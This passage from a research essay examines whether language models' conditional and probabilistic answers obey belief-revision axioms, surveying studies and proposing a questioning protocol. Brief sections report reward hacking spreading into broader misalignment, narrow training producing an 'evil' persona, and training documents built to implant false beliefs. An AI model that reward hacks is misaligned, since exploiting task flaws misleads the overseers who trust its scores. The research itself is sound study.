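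Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to give Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, false beliefs, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. For comparison, they put each false fact in the most convincing prompt they could find. Both the trained and the prompted models used the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when the researchers told the models to answer according to what they really believed, or had another model argue against them, the prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the trained models usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge.

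So even when a prompt presents a premise as true, a model may treat it more like a supposition than something it has learned. Facts implanted by training may not be fully learned either. Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. One probe relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted facts a little like suppositions. The researchers warn that a model may represent an implanted fact differently from a true one without disbelieving it.

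Training can also supply an explanation that the model would otherwise have to find. Slocum and colleagues based their documents on detailed descriptions of a world in which the false fact was true, including background and consequences. If the documents about Jones explain that the general had run out of brave soldiers, the model can learn that the general sent Jones and still think Jones is a coward. We would then know what the model believes after learning both the fact and the explanation, but not what it would have concluded from the fact alone.

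Even if a trained-in belief passes tests like these, it may not affect later training as we would expect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task. A model that learns to reward hack in training can start to behave badly in other ways, but describing reward hacking as acceptable in the training prompt can prevent that spread. They tried to get the same effect by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

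The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even in debates. But after it learned to reward hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the prompt. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did affect later behaviour as intended, so Jose and Stastny think the difficulty is overriding an association the model already has. The belief in this study was about what is acceptable, so the result may not apply to beliefs about plain facts.

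We still have to ask a model questions after training a belief into it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that we have to check for a trained-in belief in much the same way as for any other, and that the model may still be playing a role.

### A protocol for asking

For most purposes, a questioner should use suppositions, because they give a stricter test and a model can suppose something it would rightly refuse to believe. The numbers in this protocol are reasonable starting points, and a questioner could change them before the test begins.

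1. **Use one framing.** Put the premise and the question in one sentence, such as "For the sake of argument, if the general sent Jones into battle, what would Jones do?" Keep the premises about the same length, and don't switch between "if he sent" and "if he has sent".

2. **Let the model suspend judgement.** Offer four answers: "Jones would run away", "Jones would not run away", "it could go either way" and "I can't answer this question". Record "it could go either way" as a rejection of both conditionals, and "I can't answer" as a blank.

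3. **Start a new conversation for each question.** Use the same settings and background instructions every time, and turn off any memory of earlier conversations.

4. **Paraphrase.** Write five versions of each question that keep the same logical content, and ask each version with the answers in two different orders.

5. **Repeat.** Ask each of these ten combinations ten times, which gives 100 answers for each question. Count a conditional as endorsed if at least 90 of them agree. If a model would give an answer 80% of the time, the chance that it reaches 90% agreement is about 38% with ten independent answers, but less than 1% with 100. A table of 20 questions needs 2,000 short conversations.

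6. **Keep unstable answers separate from suspended judgement.** If half the answers are "run away" and half are "not run away", the model has not told us that it could go either way. Record a blank and note that the answers were unstable.

7. **Check for deference and role-play.** Ask some of the questions again after saying that the user expects Jones to run, and again after saying that the user expects him not to. Then ask them with a note that this is not a story and that the model should answer from its own view of the facts. If the answers change, don't use them as evidence of what the model believes.

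8. **Count the answers directly.** Fixed answers avoid the need for another model to interpret free text. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), one AI judge found that models' texts were slightly less faithful to false information than to true information, while another judge put the difference at three to four times as much.

9. **Test learning separately.** Begin these questions with "A reliable source has confirmed that the general has sent Jones into battle." In a separate conversation, give the model the same report and ask whether the general has sent Jones. If it doesn't say yes, it hasn't accepted the premise, and its other answers don't measure learning. Put the remaining answers in their own table and test them against the learning axioms, not the AGM or KM axioms.

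## How consistent are language models' conditional answers?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a language model's answers satisfy the AGM axioms or Kraus and colleagues' rules. A direct test would record which conditionals a model endorses under many suppositions, then check whether any ranking fits them. Existing studies instead ask models to judge inferences, compare their probabilities for related events, or read their internal activity. The results bear on some of the axioms, but often indirectly.

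Park and colleagues came closest to testing AGM theory when they withdrew a premise after a model had answered. Before the withdrawal, the ten models were right 63.1% of the time on FOLIO and 52.7% on ProofWriter, two sets of logic problems. Afterward, when the remaining premises still supported the original answer, the models gave that answer only 30.9% and 28.6% of the time. But the correct answers depended on premises in the prompt, so the experiment measures how well models use the evidence they are given, not whether their own beliefs are consistent with one another.

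### Judging an inference and obeying it

In most studies of inference, researchers ask a model whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The axioms are instead about whether a model that endorses the premises also endorses the conclusion. A model may correctly judge that "Ann misses the meeting" follows from "if the train is late, Ann misses the meeting" and "the train is late", but endorse both premises in separate conversations and reject the conclusion in a third.

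Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put such questions to 29 models that are now outdated. They wrote 20 versions of each inference, and 20 more with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled". On inferences that logicians agree about, no model got more than 90% right when it had to answer yes or no immediately.

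More recent models do better on the simplest inferences. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared four reasoning models with three others on 200 problems. The reasoning models were almost perfect at inferring "the ground is wet" from "it is raining" and "if it rains, the ground gets wet", and at inferring "it is not raining" from "the ground is not wet" and the same conditional.

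Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 older models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 20 patterns that use generalizations with exceptions, such as "birds fly". If we read "birds fly" as "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies", we can compare these patterns with the axioms too:

| Inference | Study | Answer scored as correct | What the axioms require |
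|---|---|---|---|
| If it rains, the ground gets wet. It is raining. So the ground is wet. | Ozeki and colleagues | yes | Yes, by AGM 3 and the closure of K |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in London. So if it is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. | Ozeki and colleagues | no | The premise alone is not enough |
| If the match is struck, it will light. So if it is soaked and struck, it will light. | Holliday and colleagues | no | They allow "no" |
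| If it is raining, it is not raining hard. So if it is raining hard, it is not raining. | Holliday and colleagues | no | No, by AGM 1, 2 and 5b |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird and a sparrow. So Tweety flies. | Kirkpatrick and Sterken | yes | Yes, by AGM 8, unless the agent thinks that if Tweety is a bird, it is not a sparrow |
| Adults are employed. College students are adults but are not employed. Sam is an adult and a college student. So Sam is not employed. | Kirkpatrick and Sterken | yes | Yes, by Cautious Monotonicity |
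| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird that does not fly. So Tweety flies. | Kirkpatrick and Sterken | no | No, by AGM 1, 2 and 5b |
| Sparrows are birds. Birds fly. So sparrows fly. | Kirkpatrick and Sterken | yes | They allow either answer |
| Quakers are pacifists. Republicans are not. Nixon is both. So Nixon is a pacifist. | Kirkpatrick and Sterken | no | They allow either answer |

A model can therefore be marked wrong without breaking an axiom. This happens if it doesn't conclude that sparrows fly, because conditionals don't have to be transitive. The ranking that the tolerance test builds from the two premises supports that conclusion, but some other rankings that fit the premises equally well do not.

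The axioms also don't settle whether Nixon is a pacifist, but AGM axiom 8 restricts what else the agent can believe. Suppose an agent accepts "if Nixon is a Quaker, he is a pacifist" and "if Nixon is a Republican, he is not a pacifist". If it also thinks that a Quaker Nixon might be a Republican, axiom 8 requires it to conclude that he is a pacifist if he is both. If it thinks that a Republican Nixon might be a Quaker, the axiom requires it to conclude that he is not a pacifist if he is both. The agent can't accept both conclusions, so it must think that a Quaker Nixon would not be a Republican or that a Republican Nixon would not be a Quaker. A direct test of the axioms would also have to include questions about whether a Quaker Nixon might be a Republican, and the reverse.

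Some of the 28 models scored very well on the patterns that experts agree about, and Claude 3 Opus got 96.5% right. But a tendency to say yes may have raised the scores. On average, the models correctly said yes 80.5% of the time when asked whether we can *defeasibly* infer from "birds fly" that one particular bird flies, but correctly said no only 25.1% of the time when asked whether this follows *deductively*. Models that did well on the first version also tended to do badly on the second.

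### "Must" and "might"

Questions with "must" and "might" are relevant to suspended judgement. Holliday and colleagues asked whether "the envelope must have been upstairs or under a bed" implies "it must have been upstairs or it must have been under a bed". Almost all the models said yes. But the inference fails for the observer of the two rooms, who thinks that the lights must be both on or both off, without thinking that they must both be on or that they must both be off. Someone who reasoned as these models did could never believe "Ann or Ben has the key" without a view about which of them has it.

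Some models also gave inconsistent judgements about the rules themselves. In one example, Fido is either inside or must be in the garden. The GPT-4 models made these three judgements:

- If it is not the case that Fido must be in the garden, Fido is inside. They accepted this inference.
- If Fido might not be in the garden, it is not the case that Fido must be there. They accepted this too.
- If Fido might not be in the garden, Fido is inside. They rejected this inference, although it follows from the other two.

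The leading models were often still inconsistent when they answered all three questions in one conversation, and the order of the questions affected how often. Bonanno's translated axioms don't use "must" or "might", so these answers don't violate any of them. But the inconsistency is a reason not to treat a model's approval of a rule as evidence that its other answers will follow the rule.

### Do reasoning models use the material conditional?

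The 2024 models mostly rejected the inference from "if the match is struck, it will light" to "if the match is soaked and struck, it will light". This inference is valid if "if" is read as the material conditional, so Holliday and colleagues concluded that models, like people, don't use that reading.

The results for reasoning models in Ozeki and colleagues' study seem to suggest the opposite. These models nearly always accepted inferences from "not A" to "if A, then B", even when A and B were unrelated. In one case, a Qwen3 model replaced "if" with the material conditional and argued that "if the Eiffel Tower is in London, then Socrates was born in Greece" follows from the fact that the Eiffel Tower is not in London.

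This reading makes suppositional beliefs useless when the agent rejects the antecedent. By the same argument, the model would have to accept that if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was *not* born in Greece. The tower could have been in London, so accepting both conditionals would break axiom 5b.

But we can't conclude that the model has these suppositional beliefs. Anyone who thinks that Socrates was born in Greece can sensibly accept the original conditional, because moving the tower wouldn't change where Socrates was born. A better test would be to ask whether Socrates was born in Greece if the tower is in London, and separately whether he was not born there. Some of the problems in the study don't test axiom 5b. One begins with "2 + 2 does not equal 5", and Bonanno's logic accepts every conditional whose antecedent is true in no state.

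The wording may also have encouraged textbook logic, since the models were asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises. When Ozeki and colleagues told the models to use common sense and consider relevance, every model's answers moved closer to everyday judgements, but no model matched them completely. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b still followed formal logic about as often as everyday judgement when the two conflicted.

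Kirkpatrick and Sterken saw a similar effect in older models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points among models that had scored above 75% with immediate answers, although it helped the GPT-4o models. In some wrong answers, models treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly" or required deductive proof. To learn what a model accepts on a supposition, a questioner should therefore ask about the supposed situation rather than what follows logically from a list of premises.

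### Comparing probabilities from separate questions

If we ask for probabilities, we can compare a model's answers with each other without first deciding which inferences are correct. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, with a low reasoning setting and a new chat for each question:

| Event | Probability | Related event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
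| A Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028 | 50% | Someone other than a Democrat wins it | 55% |
| At the end of October 2026, Russia holds 70% or more of Donbass | 60% | Russia holds 75% or more of it | 80% |
| Direct conflict between India and Pakistan kills 1,000 people or more before 2027 | 3% | The number of deaths reaches four figures by then | 10% |

If a questioner counts any probability above 75% as belief, the Donbass answers would also break deductive closure, because the model would believe that Russia will control at least 75% of the region but not that it will control at least 70%. The answers about India and Pakistan bear on axiom 6, because the two questions mean the same thing. These examples don't show how common such violations are.

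Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured how far seven recent models departed from the law of total probability. For an event X and a set of possibilities z, exactly one of which is true, the law is:

P(X) = the sum over all z of P(z) × P(X | z)

In one problem, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The model sees how accurate each source has been and must work out whether one of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore:

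(0.258 × 0.114) + (0.742 × 0.374) ≈ 0.307

Potash asked for P(X), each P(z) and each P(X | z) in separate calls, so that no answer could influence another. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The residual measures inconsistency as the gap between the model's direct answer for P(X) and the value calculated from its answers for P(z) and P(X | z), with both expressed in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

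### One residual by hand

One of the problems gives a model this record of 300 batteries, showing how many kept more than 80% of their capacity:

| Production line | Slow charging: kept / did not keep | Fast charging: kept / did not keep |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 110 / 29 | 3 / 20 |
| Newer | 22 / 35 | 36 / 45 |

The model has to suppose that we pick one of the 300 batteries at random and charge it slowly, whichever line it came from, and then estimate how likely that battery is to keep its capacity.

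1. The older line made 162 of the 300 batteries, so the chance of picking one of these is 0.54. The chance for the newer line is 0.46.
2. With slow charging, 110 of 139 older-line batteries kept their capacity, or 0.791. For the newer line it was 22 of 57, or 0.386.
3. Combining these gives (0.54 × 0.791) + (0.46 × 0.386) ≈ 0.605.
4. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the right probability for every part of this calculation, but its direct answer was 0.6735.
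5. In log-odds, 0.6735 is 0.724 and 0.605 is 0.426. The residual is 0.724 − 0.426 ≈ 0.30.

The number 0.6735 is the share of slow-charged batteries that kept their capacity (132 out of 196). It would be the right answer if we had *learned* that the battery had been slow-charged. Slow charging was more common on the older line, whose batteries did better with it, so learning this would make it more likely that the battery came from that line. But the prompt told the model to suppose slow charging regardless of the line, so DeepSeek should not have treated it as evidence of where the battery was made.

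GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging. Otherwise, all seven models' answers to questions of this kind were almost perfectly consistent. The example therefore shows how a residual arises, but not how often models confuse supposing with learning.

### Noise and persistent inconsistency

A residual may come from a model that gives slightly different answers to different wordings, or from judgements that conflict however we phrase the questions. Potash separated these by asking some questions in three wordings. Residuals of +0.4, 0 and −0.4 average to zero, which suggests noise. Residuals of +0.3 in all three wordings suggest a real conflict. An average of three answers still contains some noise, so Potash subtracted an estimate of it:

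(persistent residual)² = average of (mean residual over the three wordings)² − (variance due to wording) / 3

These are the results for problems like the one about the textile plant, where the model has to infer a hidden fact:

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
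| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The direct and combined answers of the two most consistent models differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but GLM's inconsistency is mostly noise, so averaging several answers would remove much of it, while Gemini's inconsistency remains when the wording changes. DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most problems but repeatedly wrong on a few, and the persistent residual gives large errors extra weight.

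Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more consistent. The two best models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and when Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the answers to wordings that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less consistent.

On the simpler problems, the models were nearly always consistent when the prompt gave every number, and less so when it used words such as "usually". On claims with several linked parts, some models were inconsistent even when they had every number. Haiku's mean residual on these claims was 0.38 with every number given and 0.80 when the prompt used words instead. Potash could not have fixed the answers by adding a constant, because the errors went in different directions on different problems.

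Inconsistent answers also tended to be inaccurate. In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, so a questioner could use the residual to find unreliable answers without knowing the truth. But the residual doesn't show whether to trust the direct answer or the combined one. The combined answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

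The estimates of persistent inconsistency come from 57 problems, so the intervals are wide. Potash also introduced every condition with the same words, "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following". A model may answer differently when we ask it to suppose that it has learned the condition than when we ask it just to assume the condition.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, used the word "assuming" with two systems, Jev and Laya, that return probabilities for a fixed list of choices. Each system sorted 2,500 short texts into narrow categories, either directly or by way of broad ones. To do the latter, it gave a probability for each broad category, then sorted the text again assuming each broad category in turn was correct.

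The probability of a broad category should equal the total for the narrow categories inside it. Joy measured how much the two differed on a scale from 0, for exact agreement, to 1. The difference averaged between 0.22 and 0.35 for Jev, depending on the dataset, and between 0.42 and 0.69 for Laya. On a set of customer requests, going through the broad categories lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Joy warns that the questions also differed in their instructions and in the choices they offered, so we can't conclude that the systems have inconsistent internal beliefs.

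Models' answers vary somewhat even when the prompt stays the same. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the probabilities that locally run models gave in response to two identical requests differed by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. A single answer from such a model can easily fall on the wrong side of a threshold for belief.

The order of the evidence can matter too. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested whether models gave the same probability when the same evidence came in a different order, and whether the effect of two pieces of evidence together matched their separate effects. Further training made a Qwen3 model more consistent, but the researchers note that good forecasts don't guarantee consistent ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models seem to change their probabilities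 more consistently in response to evidence.

### Which beliefs survive a supposition?

Two beliefs with the same probability can respond differently to a supposition. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) similarly argues that a model may reach the same prediction from a lot of evidence or a little, and that we can tell which only by giving it new evidence.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied this in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They didn't ask the models for probabilities. Instead, they trained probes to estimate them from the models' internal activity:

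1. For each statement, a probe gives probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither". The examples of "neither" use invented names, such as a city called Norminsk.
2. The model counts as believing a statement if "true" is the most probable class, and as disbelieving it if "false" is.
3. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the model counts as believing.
4. For each believed statement P, and every other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve, another probe reads a sentence of the form "Given x, P."
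5. The stability of P is the share of these sentences for which the probability of "true" is above t.

If a model believes that Surat is in India, and this belief stays above the threshold for 880 out of 1,000 other statements, the belief's stability is 0.88. The typical average stability was also 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are, compared with 0.71 for beliefs about what drugs treat and 0.74 for word definitions.

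The measure is a graded version of Leitgeb's stability condition. It also relates to AGM axiom 4, under which an agent keeps all its beliefs when it supposes something it hasn't ruled out, so every belief should have a stability of 1. If we took the probe's readings as endorsements, a typical model would violate the axiom for about 12% of pairs of statements about cities and 29% of pairs about drugs.

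But the probe's training labels already depended on something like axiom 4. Dies and colleagues labelled "Given x, P" as true whenever P was true and x was not false, even if the two were unrelated. This is appropriate when the agent believes x, but when the agent has no view about x, only revision requires it to keep P. The apparent violations could therefore be probe errors, or the models may represent these suppositions in a way that doesn't match the labels. The measure also leaves out suppositions that the models disbelieve, so the study doesn't show what they accept on those.

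Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" could all come from one coherent set. At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent for any model and subject, but most needed only small adjustments to become so. The median adjustment per probability was about 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for definitions.

The exact test is very strict, because it compares numbers from separately trained probes and allows almost no rounding error. It also uses an unusual kind of probability, and requires that "Given x, P" be no more probable than P. An ordinary conditional probability can be higher. For example, a die is more likely to show a six given that the number is even. Failing the exact test therefore doesn't show that a model's ordinary conditional probabilities conflict.

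Dies and colleagues' second method used sentences of the form "x and P". Swapping the two halves changed the probabilities, even though the two versions are logically equivalent. This method ranked beliefs in a similar order to the first one, but put most of the stability scores close to 1. So we can compare the stability of two beliefs measured by the same method, but a score means little unless we know which method produced it.

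To see whether stability affects what models say, the researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged it three times with messages such as "Are you sure about that? Could you check your answer again?" After each message, they recorded the probability of the model's original answer. If it went from 0.90 to 0.80, then to 0.85, and stayed there, the average movement would be (0.10 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 = 0.05.

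The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026, and the 95% interval included zero in 24 combinations. It was entirely above zero in 11 and entirely below zero in one. Movement in either direction counted, so a larger number doesn't mean that the model gave up its answer. The challenges contained no evidence, so the experiment tests how models react to doubt, not what they accept on a supposition.

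### Can models predict their own answers?

On Leitgeb's reading of the suppositional set, we need to know what a model would believe if it believed φ. Asking the model "If a prompt told you that the train was late, would you say that Ann misses the meeting?" may not tell us this, because the question is about the model's own answer, not about Ann. A model could accept that if the train is late, Ann misses the meeting, and still be wrong about what it would say.

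*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested a related ability by asking models to change an input, such as a description of a house, so that their own prediction about it would change. The models could do this, but they made much larger changes than necessary. Telling them to predict how they would respond to the new description in a fresh conversation made little difference overall. The researchers also noticed that these predictions were often wrong, although they didn't measure how often.

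Training can help a model predict how changes to a prompt would affect its behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers edited prompts, recorded how a model's behaviour changed, and used the results to train the model to predict the effects of other edits. Both models trained this way became substantially better at it. The researchers don't claim that the models were introspecting, and a model might learn such patterns in its own behaviour much as an outside observer would. For now, it is safer to change the prompt and see how the model answers than to ask it to predict its answer.

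### Coherent probabilities and consistent beliefs

The racehorse and raffle examples showed that coherent probabilities don't guarantee beliefs that satisfy the AGM axioms. Axiom 4 can also fail, even when the model's reasoning is sensible. Suppose a model believes anything to which it gives a probability of at least 85%. It thinks there is a 20% chance of snow, that trains always run on time without snow, and that half of them are late when it snows. It therefore gives Ann's train a 90% chance of being on time, and believes it will be. It has no belief about whether it will snow, because the chance of no snow is only 80%. But on the supposition that it snows, the chance that the train is on time falls to 50%, so the model gives up its belief about the train, which violates axiom 4.

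The model's beliefs can also satisfy the axioms when its probabilities are incoherent. Suppose exactly one of Ann, Ben and Cath has the key, and the model has no view about who has it. A ranking in which all three possibilities tie represents this. But if we ask the model for probabilities, it might give each person 50%, for a total of 150%.

So we can't infer from GPT-6.1 Sol's small residuals that its yes-or-no answers would pass the tolerance test, or from Gemini 3.8 Flash's larger ones that its answers would fail. A condition such as Leitgeb's can connect probabilities to AGM beliefs, but it requires more than coherence.

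### When the answers almost fit

The AGM axioms don't distinguish small violations from large ones. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that they describe rational revision, so a real case that breaks them counts as irrational. That makes sense if we want a standard for judging a model, but if we want to know what the model believes, even one violation can mean that no frame fits its answers.

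This standard is very demanding for a large table. Suppose a model's answers come from a single ranking, but each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that a table of 100 answers contains no mistakes is then 0.98^100, or about 13%. Many tables with mistakes would fail the test, even though the ranking explains nearly all of the model's answers.

We could instead count how many answers we would have to remove before the table passes. To interpret that count, we should compare it with the count for tables with the same answers shuffled among the questions. If we need to remove three answers from the real table and 30 from a typical shuffled one, a ranking explains a lot about the model, though not everything.

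Small errors in probability can still matter when there is a threshold. Dies and colleagues warn that a small adjustment to their probabilities might change a belief's stability score. With a threshold of 85%, a drop of 2 percentage points turns a belief at 86% into no belief. A questioner can reduce this problem by leaving a blank for any answer close to the threshold, though this makes the table less complete.

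Asking more often also helps with noise, but combining the answers can create new conflicts. Suppose that we ask three questions about what happens if the train is late, each in three wordings:

| Wording | Does Ann miss the meeting? | Does Ben chair it? | Does Ann miss it and Ben chair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

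The answers within each wording are consistent, but the majority answers across wordings break axiom 1. A questioner should therefore test the table for each wording as well as the combined table.

The separate tables can also suggest where a conflict comes from. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that if a prompt only rules out possibilities and doesn't change how the rest are ranked, the conclusions obey several of Kraus and colleagues' rules, including a form of Cautious Monotonicity. So if a model breaks one of these rules, either its answers contain errors or a new supposition has changed its ranking as well as ruling out possibilities. More sampling can correct random errors. If the same conflict appears in every wording however often we ask, no single ranking describes the model's conditionals on that subject.

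## Whose beliefs are they, and do they predict behaviour?

A Kripke-Lewis frame represents the beliefs of one agent, so before we put answers in a table we have to decide which ones come from the same agent. This is easy with a person, but a language model may be talking to thousands of people at once, playing a tutor for one and a pirate for another. If its answers conflict, the model may be incoherent, or there may be several believers, each coherent.

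### The network, the conversation and the character

Anyone who attributes beliefs to a language model has to decide what those beliefs belong to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem and point out that it arises even for someone who treats the beliefs as a useful fiction.

The simplest candidate for the holder of the beliefs is the trained network, meaning an architecture together with its weights, the numbers learned in training. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher David Chalmers rejects it because a network is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, stays the same throughout a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts a network's behaviour well enough. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022)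 takes a similar view of networks trained to continue text. Such a network starts without any particular set of beliefs, and the text so far narrows down what the hypothetical author of that text would believe.

The hardware is no better a candidate for what holds the beliefs, because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from a server in Texas, and each server may be handling many unrelated conversations.

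In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. One version is the virtual instance, the network as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. But a company's software may switch to a different network during the conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues through the switch because the new network takes over the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance.

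The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects both, because he thinks that only the transcript and similar weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores internal results for each token and uses them later. When Llama 3 70B has processed 100 tokens and predicts what follows the next one, these stored results give it 64,000 links to the earlier text, each carrying 128 numbers. Birch could answer that anyone with the transcript and the weights can recompute the stored results. A questioner can therefore save a transcript and restart the conversation from the same point as often as necessary.

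Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that beliefs belong to a persona, a character such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to play. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to character traits. They have also found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. On this view, the believer could be a persona within one conversation, or the same persona wherever a network plays it.

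### Which answers can share a table

Suppose that a user tells a model that Ben has offered to drive Ann if her train is late. The model then accepts "if the train is late, Ann makes the meeting". In another conversation, where nobody has mentioned Ben, it accepts "if the train is late, Ann misses the meeting". If we put both answers in one table under the same supposition, they break axiom 5b. Whether we should do so depends on who has the beliefs:

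| Believer | Answers that can share a table | What to do with Ben's offer |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Answers from all conversations and personas | Add it to the supposition |
| One conversation | Answers from the same point in that conversation | Treat it as something the believer has learned |
| A thread | The same, even if another network has taken over | Treat it as something the believer has learned |
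| A persona across conversations | Answers from every conversation with that persona | Add it to the supposition |

If the believer is the network, the first answer should be treated as a response to the supposition "the train is late and Ben has offered to drive", and the conflict disappears. This is only an approximation, because supposing that Ben has made an offer can differ from learning that he has. It also doesn't resolve conflicts between personas. Suppose the tutor thinks that Ann would miss the meeting and the pirate thinks that she wouldn't. "You are a pirate" is not a supposition about trains, so adding it to the supposition can't remove the conflict, and the network has no settled view.

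If the believer is one conversation, the questioner can save the transcript at one point and ask each question in a separate copy. Each answer then shows how the conversation would have continued if that question had come next. Asking all the questions in one conversation could let each answer affect the next, while asking each in a new conversation seems to question a different believer each time. However, new conversations that start with the same background instructions are a special case of the copying method, in which the saved transcript contains only the instructions.

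The questioner must still count the copies as one believer. If each copy had its own table, every table would contain a single answer, and no two answers could conflict. Goldstein and Lederman similarly want to avoid dividing a system into too many believers. It is reasonable to make a table for each conversation or persona and then test whether one ranking fits several of them together. If the tutor's and the pirate's answers about trains fit the same ranking, one believer is enough to account for those answers.

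### Is a fitting frame enough for belief?

Smolin and Wilder quote Goldstein and Lederman's interpretationist definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. "Well enough" allows for some mistakes, so a ranking that explains 97 of a model's 100 answers could still give the model's beliefs.

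Interpretationists disagree about what evidence to use. Donald Davidson's interpreter has only a person's behaviour, and must work out their beliefs and the meanings of their words together. Lewis instead imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how to get from those facts to what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Lewis's version, unlike Davidson's, lets an interpreter look at an AI system's internal mechanisms.

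This difference matters for a program that looks up its answers in a stored ranking. Lewis's interpreter could look inside the program and find the ranking. Daniel Dennett also interprets systems by their behaviour, but according to *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025), he instead requires that treating a system as a believer explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Once we know that the program reads from a stored ranking, attributing beliefs to it may add nothing to the explanation.

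Dispositionalists define belief by what someone would do in various circumstances. Stalnaker (1984) holds that a person believes something when they are inclined to do what would probably get them what they want, supposing that this belief and their other beliefs were true. An assistant that wants Ann to reach her meeting and believes her train is late would tend to order a taxi.

We can extend this to conditional beliefs with bets that are called off if the supposition is false. If a model accepts an even bet that Ann will miss the meeting, and nobody pays if the train is on time, it acts as though she is more likely than not to miss the meeting if the train is late. These bets measure what someone believes given φ, not what they think would have happened if φ had been true.

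The best examples for dispositionalists are language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written memory and a routine for making plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe one that had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions. Its conversations would be hard to explain without that goal. Eric Schwitzgebel, also a dispositionalist, counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so on his view a system that acts like a believer but has no experiences would be a borderline case.

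Representationalists hold that a system must have a suitable internal state to have a belief. According to Chalmers, many of their theories require that the state carry information about what it represents and that the system use the state appropriately. Researchers have tested both conditions on a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained a probe to read from the network's internal activity whether a particular square held a black tile. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

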